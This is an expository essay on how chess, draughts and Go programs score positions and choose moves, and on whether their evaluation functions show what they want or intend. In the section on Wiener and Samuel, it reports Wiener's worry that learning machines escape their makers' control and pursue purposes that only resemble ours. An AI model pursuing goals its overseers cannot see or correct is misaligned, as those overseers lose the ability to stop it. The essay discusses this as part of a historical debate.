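# Attributing intentions to game-playing programs from their evaluation functions

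## What does a game-playing program optimise when it picks a move?

A game-playing program chooses moves in a board game such as chess, draughts or Go. Strong programs examine positions that could arise from the current one, assign numbers to them, and use the numbers to choose a move. People who watch these programs tend to describe the play as they would a human player's, saying that the program wants the pawn or is trying to hold a draw. Programmers can state exactly what the numbers are and where they come from. Whether we can also infer from the numbers what a program wants, or whether "wants" is even the right word, is a separate question, as much for philosophers of mind as for computer scientists. It is hard to judge without some understanding of how these programs work, which is simpler than the quality of their play suggests.

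### The game tree

In chess, draughts and Go, two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) uses the usual definition of a tree for any game of this sort, in which the nodes are positions and a position's children are the positions one legal move away. The current position is the root, and each level below it is one ply, a single move by one player. The leaves are finished games, and the rules give each a value, by convention +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This value, the terminal utility, is the only number in the process that comes from the rules, so a programmer or a training procedure has to supply the rest.

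A program that had the complete game tree would need nothing else to pick its move. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) pointed out that every chess position is either won for White, won for Black or drawn, and that a machine could in principle find out which by following every line to its end and working backwards. In some games, a simple rule replaces this search. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a little binary arithmetic on the pile sizes shows who is winning, and engineers had already built a machine that played it perfectly. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a rule.

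A program also can't choose a move by searching every line of play to the end of the game. A typical chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly a thousand possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes about 10^120 lines of play from the opening position. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, which would need about 10^43 entries. These numbers are so large that faster hardware does not help much.

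### Scoring an unfinished game

A practical program therefore stops after a certain number of plies. At this depth, called the search horizon, most games are unfinished and the rules give no value for them, so the program uses an evaluation function. *Board Games* (Helmert, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, defines this as any function that assigns a real number to each position. The search then treats that number as though the game had ended there with that utility. A good evaluation function gives high numbers to positions with good winning chances and is quick to compute, but neither property is part of the definition.

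Shannon's example, which he offered only as an illustration, is a weighted sum:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each letter stands for a number counted from the board, and Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which chess players regard as weaknesses, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The dots stand for further terms that a serious program would include.

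Such a score is easy to work out by hand. In one position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The kings cancel. White's rook adds 5, Black's knight subtracts 3 and Black's extra pawn subtracts 1, so White is ahead by 1 on material. Black's pawn on a7 is isolated, because no other black pawn stands on a neighbouring file, and that adds 0.5 for White. White has 20 legal moves (12 with the rook, 2 with the king, 6 with the pawns). Black would have 17 if it were Black's turn (7 with the knight, 2 with the king, 8 with the pawns). The difference of 3 adds 0.3, which brings the score to +1.8.

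That figure is in units of pawns, so it means roughly that White stands as well as a player who is nearly two pawns up with everything else equal. It is not a probability of winning. The only part of the formula that relates to winning is the king's weight of 200, which Shannon described as an artificial way of including checkmate. Any weight would do, provided that it exceeded everything else on the board combined. We cannot tell from the formula whether a program that maximises this sum is aiming to win or only to make the sum large.

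The other weights are less certain. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates, and he considered the underlying principles only statistically valid, since probably any of them has counterexamples. Adding the terms also assumes that each feature contributes independently, which Helmert calls usually wrong but acceptable. Changing the weights changes the style of play. Shannon remarked that weighting positional weaknesses heavily would produce a positional player.

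Shannon did not consider it a defect that the scores take many values, although an exact evaluation would have only three, for a win, a draw and a loss. The scores reflect the fact that a fallible player can win easily with an extra queen but finds it very hard to win with an extra pawn. If both positions are won, they are equally good for a perfect player. Shannon imagined that two perfect players would sit down, look at the pieces for a moment, and end the game with a resignation or an agreed draw.

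The sum can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting the pieces puts White a queen ahead. So Shannon restricted the function to quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress. The endgame above qualifies because neither side can capture anything on the next move. Later engines kept both the sum and the restriction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, scored positions with a weighted sum of many more features. Stockfish first ran a small extra search to play out any pending captures.

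### Minimax on a tree with four tips

The program must still use the scores at the horizon to choose a move at the root. Suppose White has two legal moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program looks two plies ahead, and its evaluation function scores the four resulting positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, works through a tree of this shape whose first three scores are 3, 6 and 2. This example uses those scores and 9 for the fourth.

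| White's move | Black's reply | Score at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | 9 |

Higher scores are better for White and worse for Black. The calculation starts at the bottom. If White plays A, Black will choose 3 over 6, so A receives a backed-up value of 3. If White plays B, Black will choose 2 over 9, so B receives 2. White therefore plays A, which has the larger value. In symbols, max{min(3, 6), min(2, 9)} = 3. This procedure is called minimax, and the line of best play it produces, here A followed by A1, is the principal variation.

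The program rejects the move that could lead to the highest score in the table, 9, because White would get that score only if Black made a mistake. Minimax scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the best reply. Helmert states that when the scores at the tips are terminal utilities, the player is guaranteed at least the computed value, whatever the opponent does. When the search stops at a horizon, the guarantee covers only the evaluation of the position reached there. If White plays A, the evaluation function will give the position two plies later at least 3, but this does not guarantee how the game will end. At White's next turn, the program runs a new search from the current position, with a horizon two plies further on.

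A deeper search repeats the same alternation of minimum and maximum, and the computing time grows quickly. For three moves by each side (six plies), Shannon estimated about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond per position.

### The alpha-beta cut

Alpha-beta search avoids much of that work by keeping two bounds, alpha and beta, as it computes the minimax value. Alpha is the highest value White can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest value to which Black can already hold White in the branch being examined. At the start, alpha is minus infinity and beta is plus infinity.

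On the tree above, the program examines A1 and A2 and gives A the value 3, which raises alpha to 3. It then finds that B1 scores 2, which lowers beta to 2 in this branch. White can get 3 by choosing A and at most 2 by choosing B, so the program abandons B without scoring B2. If B2's score is x, then min(2, x) is at most 2, and so max{3, min(2, x)} is 3 for any x. The cut therefore changes neither the backed-up value at the root nor the chosen move, which is why Cohen-Solal calls this an exact form of pruning.

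Alpha-beta gives less information about the rejected move than full minimax does. If B2 had scored −50, full minimax would have given B a value of −50, whereas alpha-beta establishes only that B is worth at most 2. The number of positions alpha-beta can skip also depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had to score all four positions to reach the same answer. For a tree with ten moves at every position and a depth of six plies, Plaat's formula for the best case, in which the best moves come first, gives 1,999 positions to score out of a million. He adds that good programs come close to this, since the first move they examine is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

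Working engines also discard branches without such proof. In 2016, for instance, Stockfish discarded branches on the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than making any available move. The assumption fails in positions where every legal move does harm, so the program used simple tests to avoid applying it there.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs made little progress with minimax. From 2006 onwards, they got further with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and averages the results, whereas minimax compares all lines down to a fixed depth. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes the four stages of Monte Carlo tree search, which the program repeats until its time runs out.

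Each iteration of Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root and selects a path through the tree built so far, favouring moves that have had good results and moves that have seldom been tried. At the edge of the tree, the search expands it, usually by adding a new position. It then evaluates the position it has reached by estimating how the game will go from there. Finally, it backs the estimate up along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating that move's average. For example, if four samples of a move have returned +1, 0, +1 and −1, the average is 0.25, and a fifth sample worth 0.5 raises it to 0.3.

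When time runs out, the program commonly plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the highest average. Cohen-Solal calls the most-visited move the safest because the search has looked furthest into its consequences. At the last step, then, the program maximises a count of visits. This count follows the averages fairly closely because the selection stage keeps revisiting moves that have done well.

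In the original form of the method, the evaluating stage uses no evaluation function. It plays random moves until the game ends and records the result, so every number in the tree is an average of real terminal utilities, though from games finished by random play. Programs of this kind rarely play at a high level. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, replaces the random games with a value network, a neural network that takes in a position and returns a number v, an estimate of the expected result on the scale from −1 to +1. The network is trained on games that the program plays against itself, and is adjusted repeatedly to bring v closer to how those games ended.

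A value of 0.2 from such a network has a definite meaning, unlike Shannon's +1.8, but different sets of results can produce the same value. Six wins and four losses in ten games average 0.2, and so do two wins and eight draws. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the same network also outputs a set of probabilities over the legal moves. These guide which moves the search examines first. With that guidance, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second in Silver and colleagues' tests, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and lost none of the games in a 100-game match.

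Averaging and minimax can choose different moves. In the four-tip tree, a plain average gives A 4.5 and B 5.5, so it picks B where minimax picks A. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this effect by sampling Black's stronger replies more often, but how averaging affects claims about the program's aims needs separate treatment.

### Belief, desire, aim and intention

The description so far has needed no psychological terms. Everyday explanations of what someone does use a looser vocabulary, which includes belief, desire and aim. A belief is a state that represents things as being a certain way, and it may be true or false. A desire is a state that favours some outcome. An aim is the outcome someone acts to bring about. A human player with White in the endgame above might believe that the black knight guards d8 and want to win the pawn on a7. Winning that pawn is her aim when she moves her rook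 to d7 to attack it.

Intention is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of it. The player may intend, a move in advance, to put the rook on d7. She may put it there with the intention of attacking the pawn. And she may put it there intentionally, rather than by letting go of the piece on the wrong square. Donald Davidson at first explained the last two through desire and belief alone. On this account, she has some favourable attitude towards attacking the pawn and believes that this move does it. He later conceded that the account does not obviously cover the first form, in which someone intends to do something but has not yet taken any step towards doing it. Michael Bratman, among others, has stressed that an intention also involves commitment, which even a person's strongest desire may lack. The player can want the pawn more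 than anything else on the board without having decided to go after it.

Intentionality, as philosophers use the word, is different from intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. The player's belief about the knight has intentionality, and so does a fear of losing the rook, although neither is an intention. Her intention to attack the pawn has it too, since it is about the pawn. The adjective "intentional" is used for both concepts. Someone could accept that the +1.8 in a chess program is about the position on the board, which is a claim about intentionality, and still deny that the program intends to win the pawn or do anything else.

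## What justifies saying that such a program wants or intends anything?

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that game-playing machines can develop strategies their makers do not understand. The simplest such machines, he wrote, choose moves by a fixed weighting much like Shannon's, and their opponents will find their personality rigid. An IBM draughts machine instead stopped from time to time to review the record of past games and look for weights that fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

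Wiener inferred that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He wrote that techniques of this kind keep the designer from effectively understanding "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". He evidently assumed that these intentions existed and that the designer might not know them. His practical worry was that if a fast machine pursues a purpose that only resembles ours, we may find out too late to stop it.

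Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

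Wiener and Samuel disagree less than this suggests. Samuel's claim is about where the machine's aims come from, while Wiener's is about who knows those aims. Samuel told his program to look for weights that correlate with winning, but he did not pick the weights it found. If one of them leads the program to give up a piece, the sacrifice follows from his instructions, but he may not know what it is for.

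It is also unclear whose intention a "subsidiary" intention is. When a manager tells an assistant to buy from the cheapest supplier, the assistant, not the manager, forms the intention to buy from a particular firm in Leeds. Samuel can't say that the machine forms its subsidiary intentions as the assistant does, because he denies that it has a will, but the programmer didn't form them either.

### Predicting a chess computer

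A decade later, Dennett (1971) took up the same kind of example in *Intentional Systems*, asking how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to use the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the circuits. He considered this pointless for a working chess computer, though it is the only way to predict a breakdown. Another way, the design stance, is to follow the program's instructions and assume that each part does its job. A predictor can do this at several levels, from transistors up to routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. Dennett thought that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict by either method.

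A human opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine is well designed for chess and asking what the best move would be. She specifies the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence and so on, with some weighting), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has, then works out the most rational move. In the endgame described earlier, White could check the black king by moving the rook to d8, but the knight on c6 would capture the rook. Anyone who assumes that the program playing White wants to keep its pieces, and knows where the knight stands, will predict some other move, without needing to see any code.

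Dennett called such predictions precarious. The predictor may be a weaker player than the machine, there may be no single best move, or the program may have a flaw that no knowledge of chess would reveal. Predictions may also depend on more than the board. Dennett's own would depend partly on whether he thought the machine had information that he couldn't see four moves ahead. The predictions still came true often enough to be useful, which he credited to the programmers.

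Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has them, because the definition does not require that it does. We will predict the same moves whether we call what we ascribe beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". The decision to take the intentional stance is pragmatic. An opponent can take it during the game, then switch to the design stance to improve the program and to the physical stance to repair the hardware, without contradicting herself. None of this requires the machine to be conscious, and Dennett granted that the rationality of a machine that only plays chess is "pinched and artificial".

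Dennett thought that more neutral words, such as "possessing information", would not avoid the issue. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read possesses its information only in a weak sense. The chess computer must possess information about the board in a stronger sense, in which the information guides its choice of move, and Dennett thought this sense was already close to belief.

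In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett went further, claiming that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a true believer. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, quotes this claim in his reading notes, *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (McCarthy, 1990). He objects that someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still not know that energy is conserved. We want to be able to make general claims, such as that nothing we say will convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5. Similarly, we could not learn from a list of correct predictions about a chess program whether there is anything for which it would give up its queen.

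### Someone who has read the evaluation function

In Dennett's example, the person playing against the chess program sees only the board. A programmer can also read the program's evaluation function and see, for example, that a rook is worth 5, a pawn 1 and each extra legal move 0.1. She may think these values record the program's desires, but whether she is still taking the intentional stance depends on how she uses them.

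Suppose she does the arithmetic. If White moves the rook to d8 and the knight captures it, Shannon's sum falls from +1.8 to −4.0, so a two-ply minimax search will reject the move. She reaches the same prediction as the opponent, but she takes the design stance, so she doesn't need to assume that the program is sensible or say that it wants anything. If someone had set the rook's weight to −5 by mistake, she would have followed the same steps and predicted very strange chess.

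The program usually scores too many positions for her to do the arithmetic. She may then use the weights as the goals in Dennett's recipe and rely on her own judgement of chess to guess what a player with those goals would do. This is taking the intentional stance, because she assumes that the program chooses well by the standard of the sum. Unlike the opponent, she doesn't have to guess the goals. Dennett calls them an "optimally weighted hierarchy of goals", which could almost describe Shannon's formula.

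Still, a stored number is a goal only under an interpretation. Dennett says that a theorist who describes some part of a system as a signal, a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message needs something to understand it. The theorist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything. Psychologists may go a long time without finding such a mechanism, but chess programmers can immediately point to the additions and comparisons in the search.

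Dennett thought any theory should progress from intentional to design explanations. The evaluation function gives someone attributing goals to a program better evidence of what those goals are, but it also lets a critic explain the same move without mentioning goals. Dennett would not have minded, since he never claimed that the intentional explanation was the only one. The critic's explanation is a greater difficulty for anyone who holds that the program's desires are among the facts about it.

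### Stich on fictions and ideal rationality

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) called much of Dennett's position close to true. But he wanted to rid it of its reliance on ideal rationality and of its instrumentalism, the view that "belief" and "desire" are tools for prediction and need not name anything real.

Stich pointed out that, on instrumentalism, an intentional description commits us to very little. Dennett had imagined two robots that behave like a certain woman, Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same outputs by a quite different method. Whatever beliefs and desires we ascribe to Mary will predict both robots' actions equally well. Similarly, full minimax and alpha-beta choose the same moves by different methods. Dennett was willing to call the ascribed states "idealized fictions".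 Stich complained that Dennett promised to make ordinary talk of beliefs respectable and then, scarcely a page later, said that beliefs as ordinarily understood don't exist. Stich resolved this by reading Dennett as offering improved successors to the ordinary concepts.

If this is right, Dennett has told us when it is useful to say that a program wants a pawn, but not whether the sentence is true in the sense most people give it. According to a passage in McCarthy's notes, Dennett later said that we attribute beliefs without waiting to find internal representations. Once we find that the strategy works, we try to interpret some of the internal states as representations. This works unusually well with a chess program, because we can find the board and the weights inside it. But we cannot infer the weights from the success of the predictions. Dennett had insisted in 1971 that a successful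 intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design.

Stich's complaint about rationality applies especially to chess. Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs to something is no use unless we suppose that it also believes what follows from them. But the rules of chess determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn, so an ideally rational player would always know which. No program for the full game comes close to this. Anyone who predicts a program's moves therefore has to say which consequences it will miss, and that depends not on rationality but on the program's search horizon and evaluation function.

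Dennett recognised the problem, writing that we start with a high regard for a chess computer's rationality, lower it as the play reveals flaws, and end up predicting from the design stance if we find enough of them. Stich preferred to keep the intentional concepts and drop the idealisation. His proposal seems better for game-playing programs, since we can state exactly how they fall short of ideal rationality. "It wants to keep its rook but looks only two plies ahead" is a more useful description than any that starts with a perfect player and takes abilities away.

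### Borrowed purposes

John Searle's objection is more basic. As Colin Allen's *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (2001) explains, Searle holds that human mental states involve understanding and are about things in their own right. In his view, a computer could pass for a human in conversation and understand nothing. If we say that its states are about something, we are speaking metaphorically, and the metaphor depends on our own minds. Searle uses the term "as-if intentionality" for cases in which a thing merely behaves as though it had a mind.

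Philosophers call this the contrast between original and derived intentionality. Printed words have only derived intentionality, because they get their meaning from the people who write and read them. Likewise, the letter R in Shannon's formula stands for rooks because Shannon decided it should, and +1.8 is about White's advantage for a similar reason. Samuel had made the corresponding claim about intentions in the ordinary sense.

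Allen notes that Dennett held in 1969 that the intentionality of computers is derived, and by 1987 was arguing that human intentionality is too. On this view, we can't say what our mental states are about without knowing what they are for, which depends on the human body's evolutionary role as a survival machine for its genes.

Dennett supported this with a story about someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. She builds a robot to carry her hibernating body there, and since she will be asleep, the robot has to look for energy, get out of danger and make plans that she could not foresee. All its goals come from her wish to survive. Dennett suggests that we are related to our genes roughly as the robot is to the sleeper, so if goals derived from something else aren't real goals, we have no real goals either.

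The argument works against anyone who thinks that origin alone disqualifies a machine. It works less well against Searle, who can answer that the sleeper has purposes to pass on, as Shannon had when he chose his letters, while genes have none to give us. Dennett's argument also doesn't show that a chess program has goals in any stronger sense than the robot does. If it succeeds, it shows that people and programs have an equal claim to having goals, but not how strong that claim is.

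The choice between these views matters most when a programmer makes a mistake. Suppose she types a plus sign instead of a minus sign before the pawn-weakness term in Shannon's evaluation function, so that the program, playing White, now prefers positions in which its own pawns are doubled and isolated. If a program's intentions are its programmer's, it is trying to avoid weak pawns and failing. Samuel's exception for malfunctions doesn't apply, because the machine is doing exactly what its code specifies. If a program's desires are whatever best predicts its behaviour, it wants weak pawns, regardless of what anyone intended. The second description is better for predicting the program's next move, though the first is more natural when explaining to the programmer what went wrong.

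### Can a program decide, or act?

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that Samuel's draughts program makes decisions. In a narrow sense, someone makes a decision just by ending up with one option, as when picking a card for a conjuror. In a broad sense, deciding includes investigating the options, evaluating them and choosing on that basis. Samuel's program does all of this when it searches ahead and scores positions, which Moor called a paradigm of decision making. The program evaluates positions with a polynomial, but Moor saw no objection in that, since a human player could use the same polynomial, only more slowly.

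Moor rejected two other reasons for doubt. The first is that deciding must be conscious. He observed that people often choose food or clothes without any idea why, and make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. The second is that people really make the decisions, using the computer as a means. Moor replied that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. American voters give one person the power to make presidential decisions, but it doesn't follow that the president can't decide anything.

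If deciding on a move means forming an intention to play it, Moor's argument shows that Samuel's program has intentions of a sort. But it shows only that the program intends to move a particular piece to a particular square. It takes a further argument to show that the program intends to win anything by doing so. The driving example is also weaker than it looks, because the driver who isn't attending to her decisions could attend to them, while the draughts program could not. A sceptic can say that unconscious decisions count as decisions only in beings that also make conscious ones.

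Lynne Rudder Baker developed this kind of scepticism in her 1981 article "Why Computers Can't Act". Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, outlines her argument in three premises: an agent must be able to form intentions, forming an intention requires a first-person perspective that cannot be reduced to third-person descriptions, and machines lack such a perspective. Baker concludes that machines are not agents, and Berkich takes her to mean that they never could be.

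The premise about the first person rests on Hector-Neri Castañeda's theory that to intend to do A is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". No description can replace the "I". Oedipus, for example, can sensibly demand that the killer of Laius be found because he doesn't know that he himself is the killer. Baker argues that machines only transform input according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information implies "that person is me". She concludes that a computer can't lie, make a promise or even try to avoid mistakes.

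Berkich argues that Baker sets too strict a standard for having an intention, though he does not claim that computers are conscious. Davidson's account in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief contains no "I shall", but it does require that the attitude and the belief cause the action in the right way. Berkich gives an example where they don't. Smith boards a plane marked "London" in order to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith gets there partly because he wanted to, but only by accident.

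Baker could answer that the belief must still be about oneself. Berkich responds that it can be about the agent even if the agent doesn't think of itself as "I". A caveman fleeing a tiger would lose valuable seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing. Berkich adds that Baker later distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which a dog has when it digs up a bone it buried, from the robust kind that she reserved for persons.

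Berkich also finds her idea of programming too narrow. She treats every machine like a toy car that steers by the notches in a plastic disk and can have only the information that someone cut into the disk. Machines with sensors and machines that learn pick up information that no programmer supplied. His example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which received a destination from mission control but mapped the ground and worked out their own routes. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

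A chess program easily satisfies the weaker requirement on self-reference. It has to keep track of which side it is playing to choose correctly between the maximum and the minimum of two scores, and chess seems to require no more self-knowledge than that. On Davidson's account, the question is then whether a high score from the evaluation function counts as a favourable attitude, and a backed-up value as a belief about what a move will achieve. Neither Baker's argument nor Berkich's reply helps answer that question. Bratman's view that intentions involve commitment to a plan adds a further condition, which belongs with the question of which outcomes a program intends.

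### The queen that comes out early

Even if a program can have aims, its evaluation function may not contain them. The best-known reason for thinking so is an anecdote from Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), which Cummins reproduces in *Inexplicit Information* (1986). A designer of chess programs criticised a rival's program by telling Dennett that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for prediction, since the designer added that an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program's many levels of explicit representation meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett concluded that the remark describes something that emerges, in an unmysterious way, from the processes that the programmer did write. He expected the relation between people's beliefs and the workings of their brains to be no more direct.

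*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler 2000) summarises Cummins's suggestion of how this might happen. A program might have one preference for moving less valuable pieces first and another for aggressive moves. Early in the game, the less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves, so the stronger pieces tend to come out soon, even though the first preference favours leaving them at home.

Shannon's formula gives the same result in a different way. It has a term for having a queen but none for where the queen stands or when it moves. Suppose each side has opened by moving its king's pawn two squares, and White is choosing between queen to h5 and knight to f3, the move chess teachers recommend. Material is level and the pawns mirror each other, so the two positions' scores differ only because of mobility. As before, White's moves are counted as if it were White's turn again.

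| White's move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +13 | +1.3 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −2 | −0.2 |

The queen alone has 13 moves from h5, and it takes three away from Black, two of them by pinning a pawn to the king. A program that looked one ply ahead would prefer the queen move to the knight move by the equivalent of one and a half pawns. Black could then develop a knight and attack the queen with it, as the designer in Dennett's story would have predicted. All of this would be hard to foresee from studying the line "+ 0.1ΔM".

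Jerry Fodor did not accept that such cases tell us much about desires. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, describes Fodor's position as Intentional Realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real states with a definite content and help to cause what we do. Chandler reports that in *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor maintained that the core cases of belief and desire involve an explicit internal representation, though he allowed that we also use the words more loosely. He compared the word "water", which we apply to many impure liquids although only the H2O in them quenches thirst. By the same reasoning, the designer's remark about the queen is a loose use. We may be able to predict the moves from it, but it doesn't explain them, because no state with that content causes them.

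The Shannon example largely supports Fodor. The mobility count produces the queen move, and someone who knew only that the program "wants its queen out" would not know why. But if explicit representation is the test, a simple chess program has a better claim to desire mobility than to desire anything a spectator would mention, a consequence Fodor might not have welcomed. Dennett, in a review hostile to the book, still recommends trying Fodor's realism first, as geneticists did when they treated genes as discrete units and later found that the molecular details did not quite match. He thought we could always fall back on instrumentalism afterwards. But he did not think that our inability to do without talk of beliefs and desires shows that they are real inner states.

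Chandler tried to find a position between the two. He proposed that a system tacitly desires an outcome if producing that outcome is the function of its behaviour and nothing inside it represents the outcome as a goal. On this account, a fungus that throttles a roundworm tacitly desires to kill it, and the chess program tacitly desires to get its queen out early. The fungus fits the definition better, because natural selection favoured the throttling for killing worms. Chandler says that the program's design was meant to bring the queen out, but in the anecdote a competitor mentions the habit as a fault. Neither Cummins's two preferences nor Shannon's mobility term is meant to produce early queen moves. If the habit is a by-product, the program does not tacitly desire it under Chandler's own definition.

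The queen case therefore limits what we can learn about a program's aims by reading its evaluation function. A program may reliably pursue an outcome that no term in the formula represents, because the terms it does contain may lead there when combined with the rules and the search. A term may also have a weight so small that it never changes which move ranks highest, and then nobody who watched the program play would attribute the corresponding desire to it.

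It also matters which description we choose, even when two fit the same game. "It wants its queen out early" and "it wants mobility" both predict queen to h5, but they make different predictions in positions where another piece would gain more moves than the queen. There, a program that uses Shannon's formula will leave the queen on its starting square. A programmer could test this directly by deleting the mobility term and checking whether the program still brings its queen out early.

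## Does the program aim at winning or at a high score?

Shannon included mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, in his formula for scoring chess positions. Having more legal moves does not itself win the game, but players who have them tend to win. He included material for the same reason. A program that uses the formula could therefore be described as trying to win or as trying to reach positions with a high score. For much of a game both descriptions predict the same moves, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

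### Two values for the same position

The rules give a terminal utility only to finished games, but these utilities determine an exact value for every other position. If the game is over at position s, the exact value V(s) is the terminal utility. Otherwise, V(s) is the highest V among the positions one move away if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. Epstein, in *Game Playing*, calls this the game-theoretic value. It is the best result the player to move can get if both sides play optimally. A program that aims at the result, and can't count on its opponent's mistakes, should choose the move that leads to the best V for its side.

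A search with a horizon computes the backed-up value instead of V. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, defines it by the same rule as V, taking the highest value on the program's turns and the lowest on its opponent's, but starts from the evaluation function's scores at the horizon instead of the results of finished games. A program that aims at a high score should choose the move with the best backed-up value.

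At the horizon, the program uses the evaluation function in place of V. *Research Re* (2024) points out that this single number has to sum up the part of the search that the program leaves out, which is much harder than recognising a win, loss or draw when the game is over.

### Five pawns up and lost

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, Black has two replies to each, and the program searches two plies. The last column of the table gives V, which the program does not have access to, for each position at the horizon.

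| White's move | Black's reply | Score at the horizon, in pawns | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +5 | −1 |
| A | A2 | +6 | +1 |
| B | B1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B2 | +1 | +1 |

The program computes max{min(5, 6), min(0, 1)} = 5 and plays A. An agent that knew the true results would compute max{min(−1, 1), min(0, 1)} = 0 and play B, which guarantees at least a draw. In the position after A1, White might have won a rook while Black has a forced checkmate too long for the search to find. The next two plies will then match the program's calculation. Black will reply with A1, leaving White five pawns ahead but in a lost position.

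Something similar happened to Chinook, a draughts program, in a game against Marion Tinsley, the human world champion for many years. Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) quotes the recollections of Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook. The program was searching 20 moves deep and reported an advantage, so Schaeffer wondered what Tinsley could know. Several moves later the reported score was level, then it favoured Tinsley, and eventually Schaeffer's side resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen to the end of the game and knew on move 11 that he would win. Chinook's mistake was its tenth move, and it would have needed to search 60 moves ahead to detect the mistake.

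### Is the score a desire or a belief?

Whether the program in the table made a mistake depends on what it was trying to achieve. We can take the evaluation function as a record of what the program wants. On this desire reading, it wants material, and A gains five pawns' worth whatever Black does. Losing the game afterwards does not show that the program chose badly by its own standard.

Alternatively, we can say that the program wants to win and takes material as a sign of winning. On this reading, a score of +5 amounts to a belief that White will very probably win, and that belief is false after A1. The program made a mistake that anyone who trusted a count of the pieces might make.

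Suppose the programmer now adds a term for king safety. The score after A1 falls to −3, and the program plays B. On the belief reading she has corrected an error, while on the desire reading she has given the program a different desire. Programmers nearly always talk as if they were correcting errors. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026), for example, states that a program plays better when its evaluation function is a good approximation of the exact minimax value, and Plaat calls the evaluation functions of almost all games crude approximations. An approximation can be inaccurate, as a belief can, but it makes no sense to call a desire for rooks inaccurate.

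This is good evidence about what programmers want from evaluation functions, but it does not settle what the program wants. A programmer building an opponent for small children, who wanted it to grab pieces and lose, would think the new term made the function worse. The standard of accuracy comes from her purpose, and Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether a program inherits its maker's purposes.

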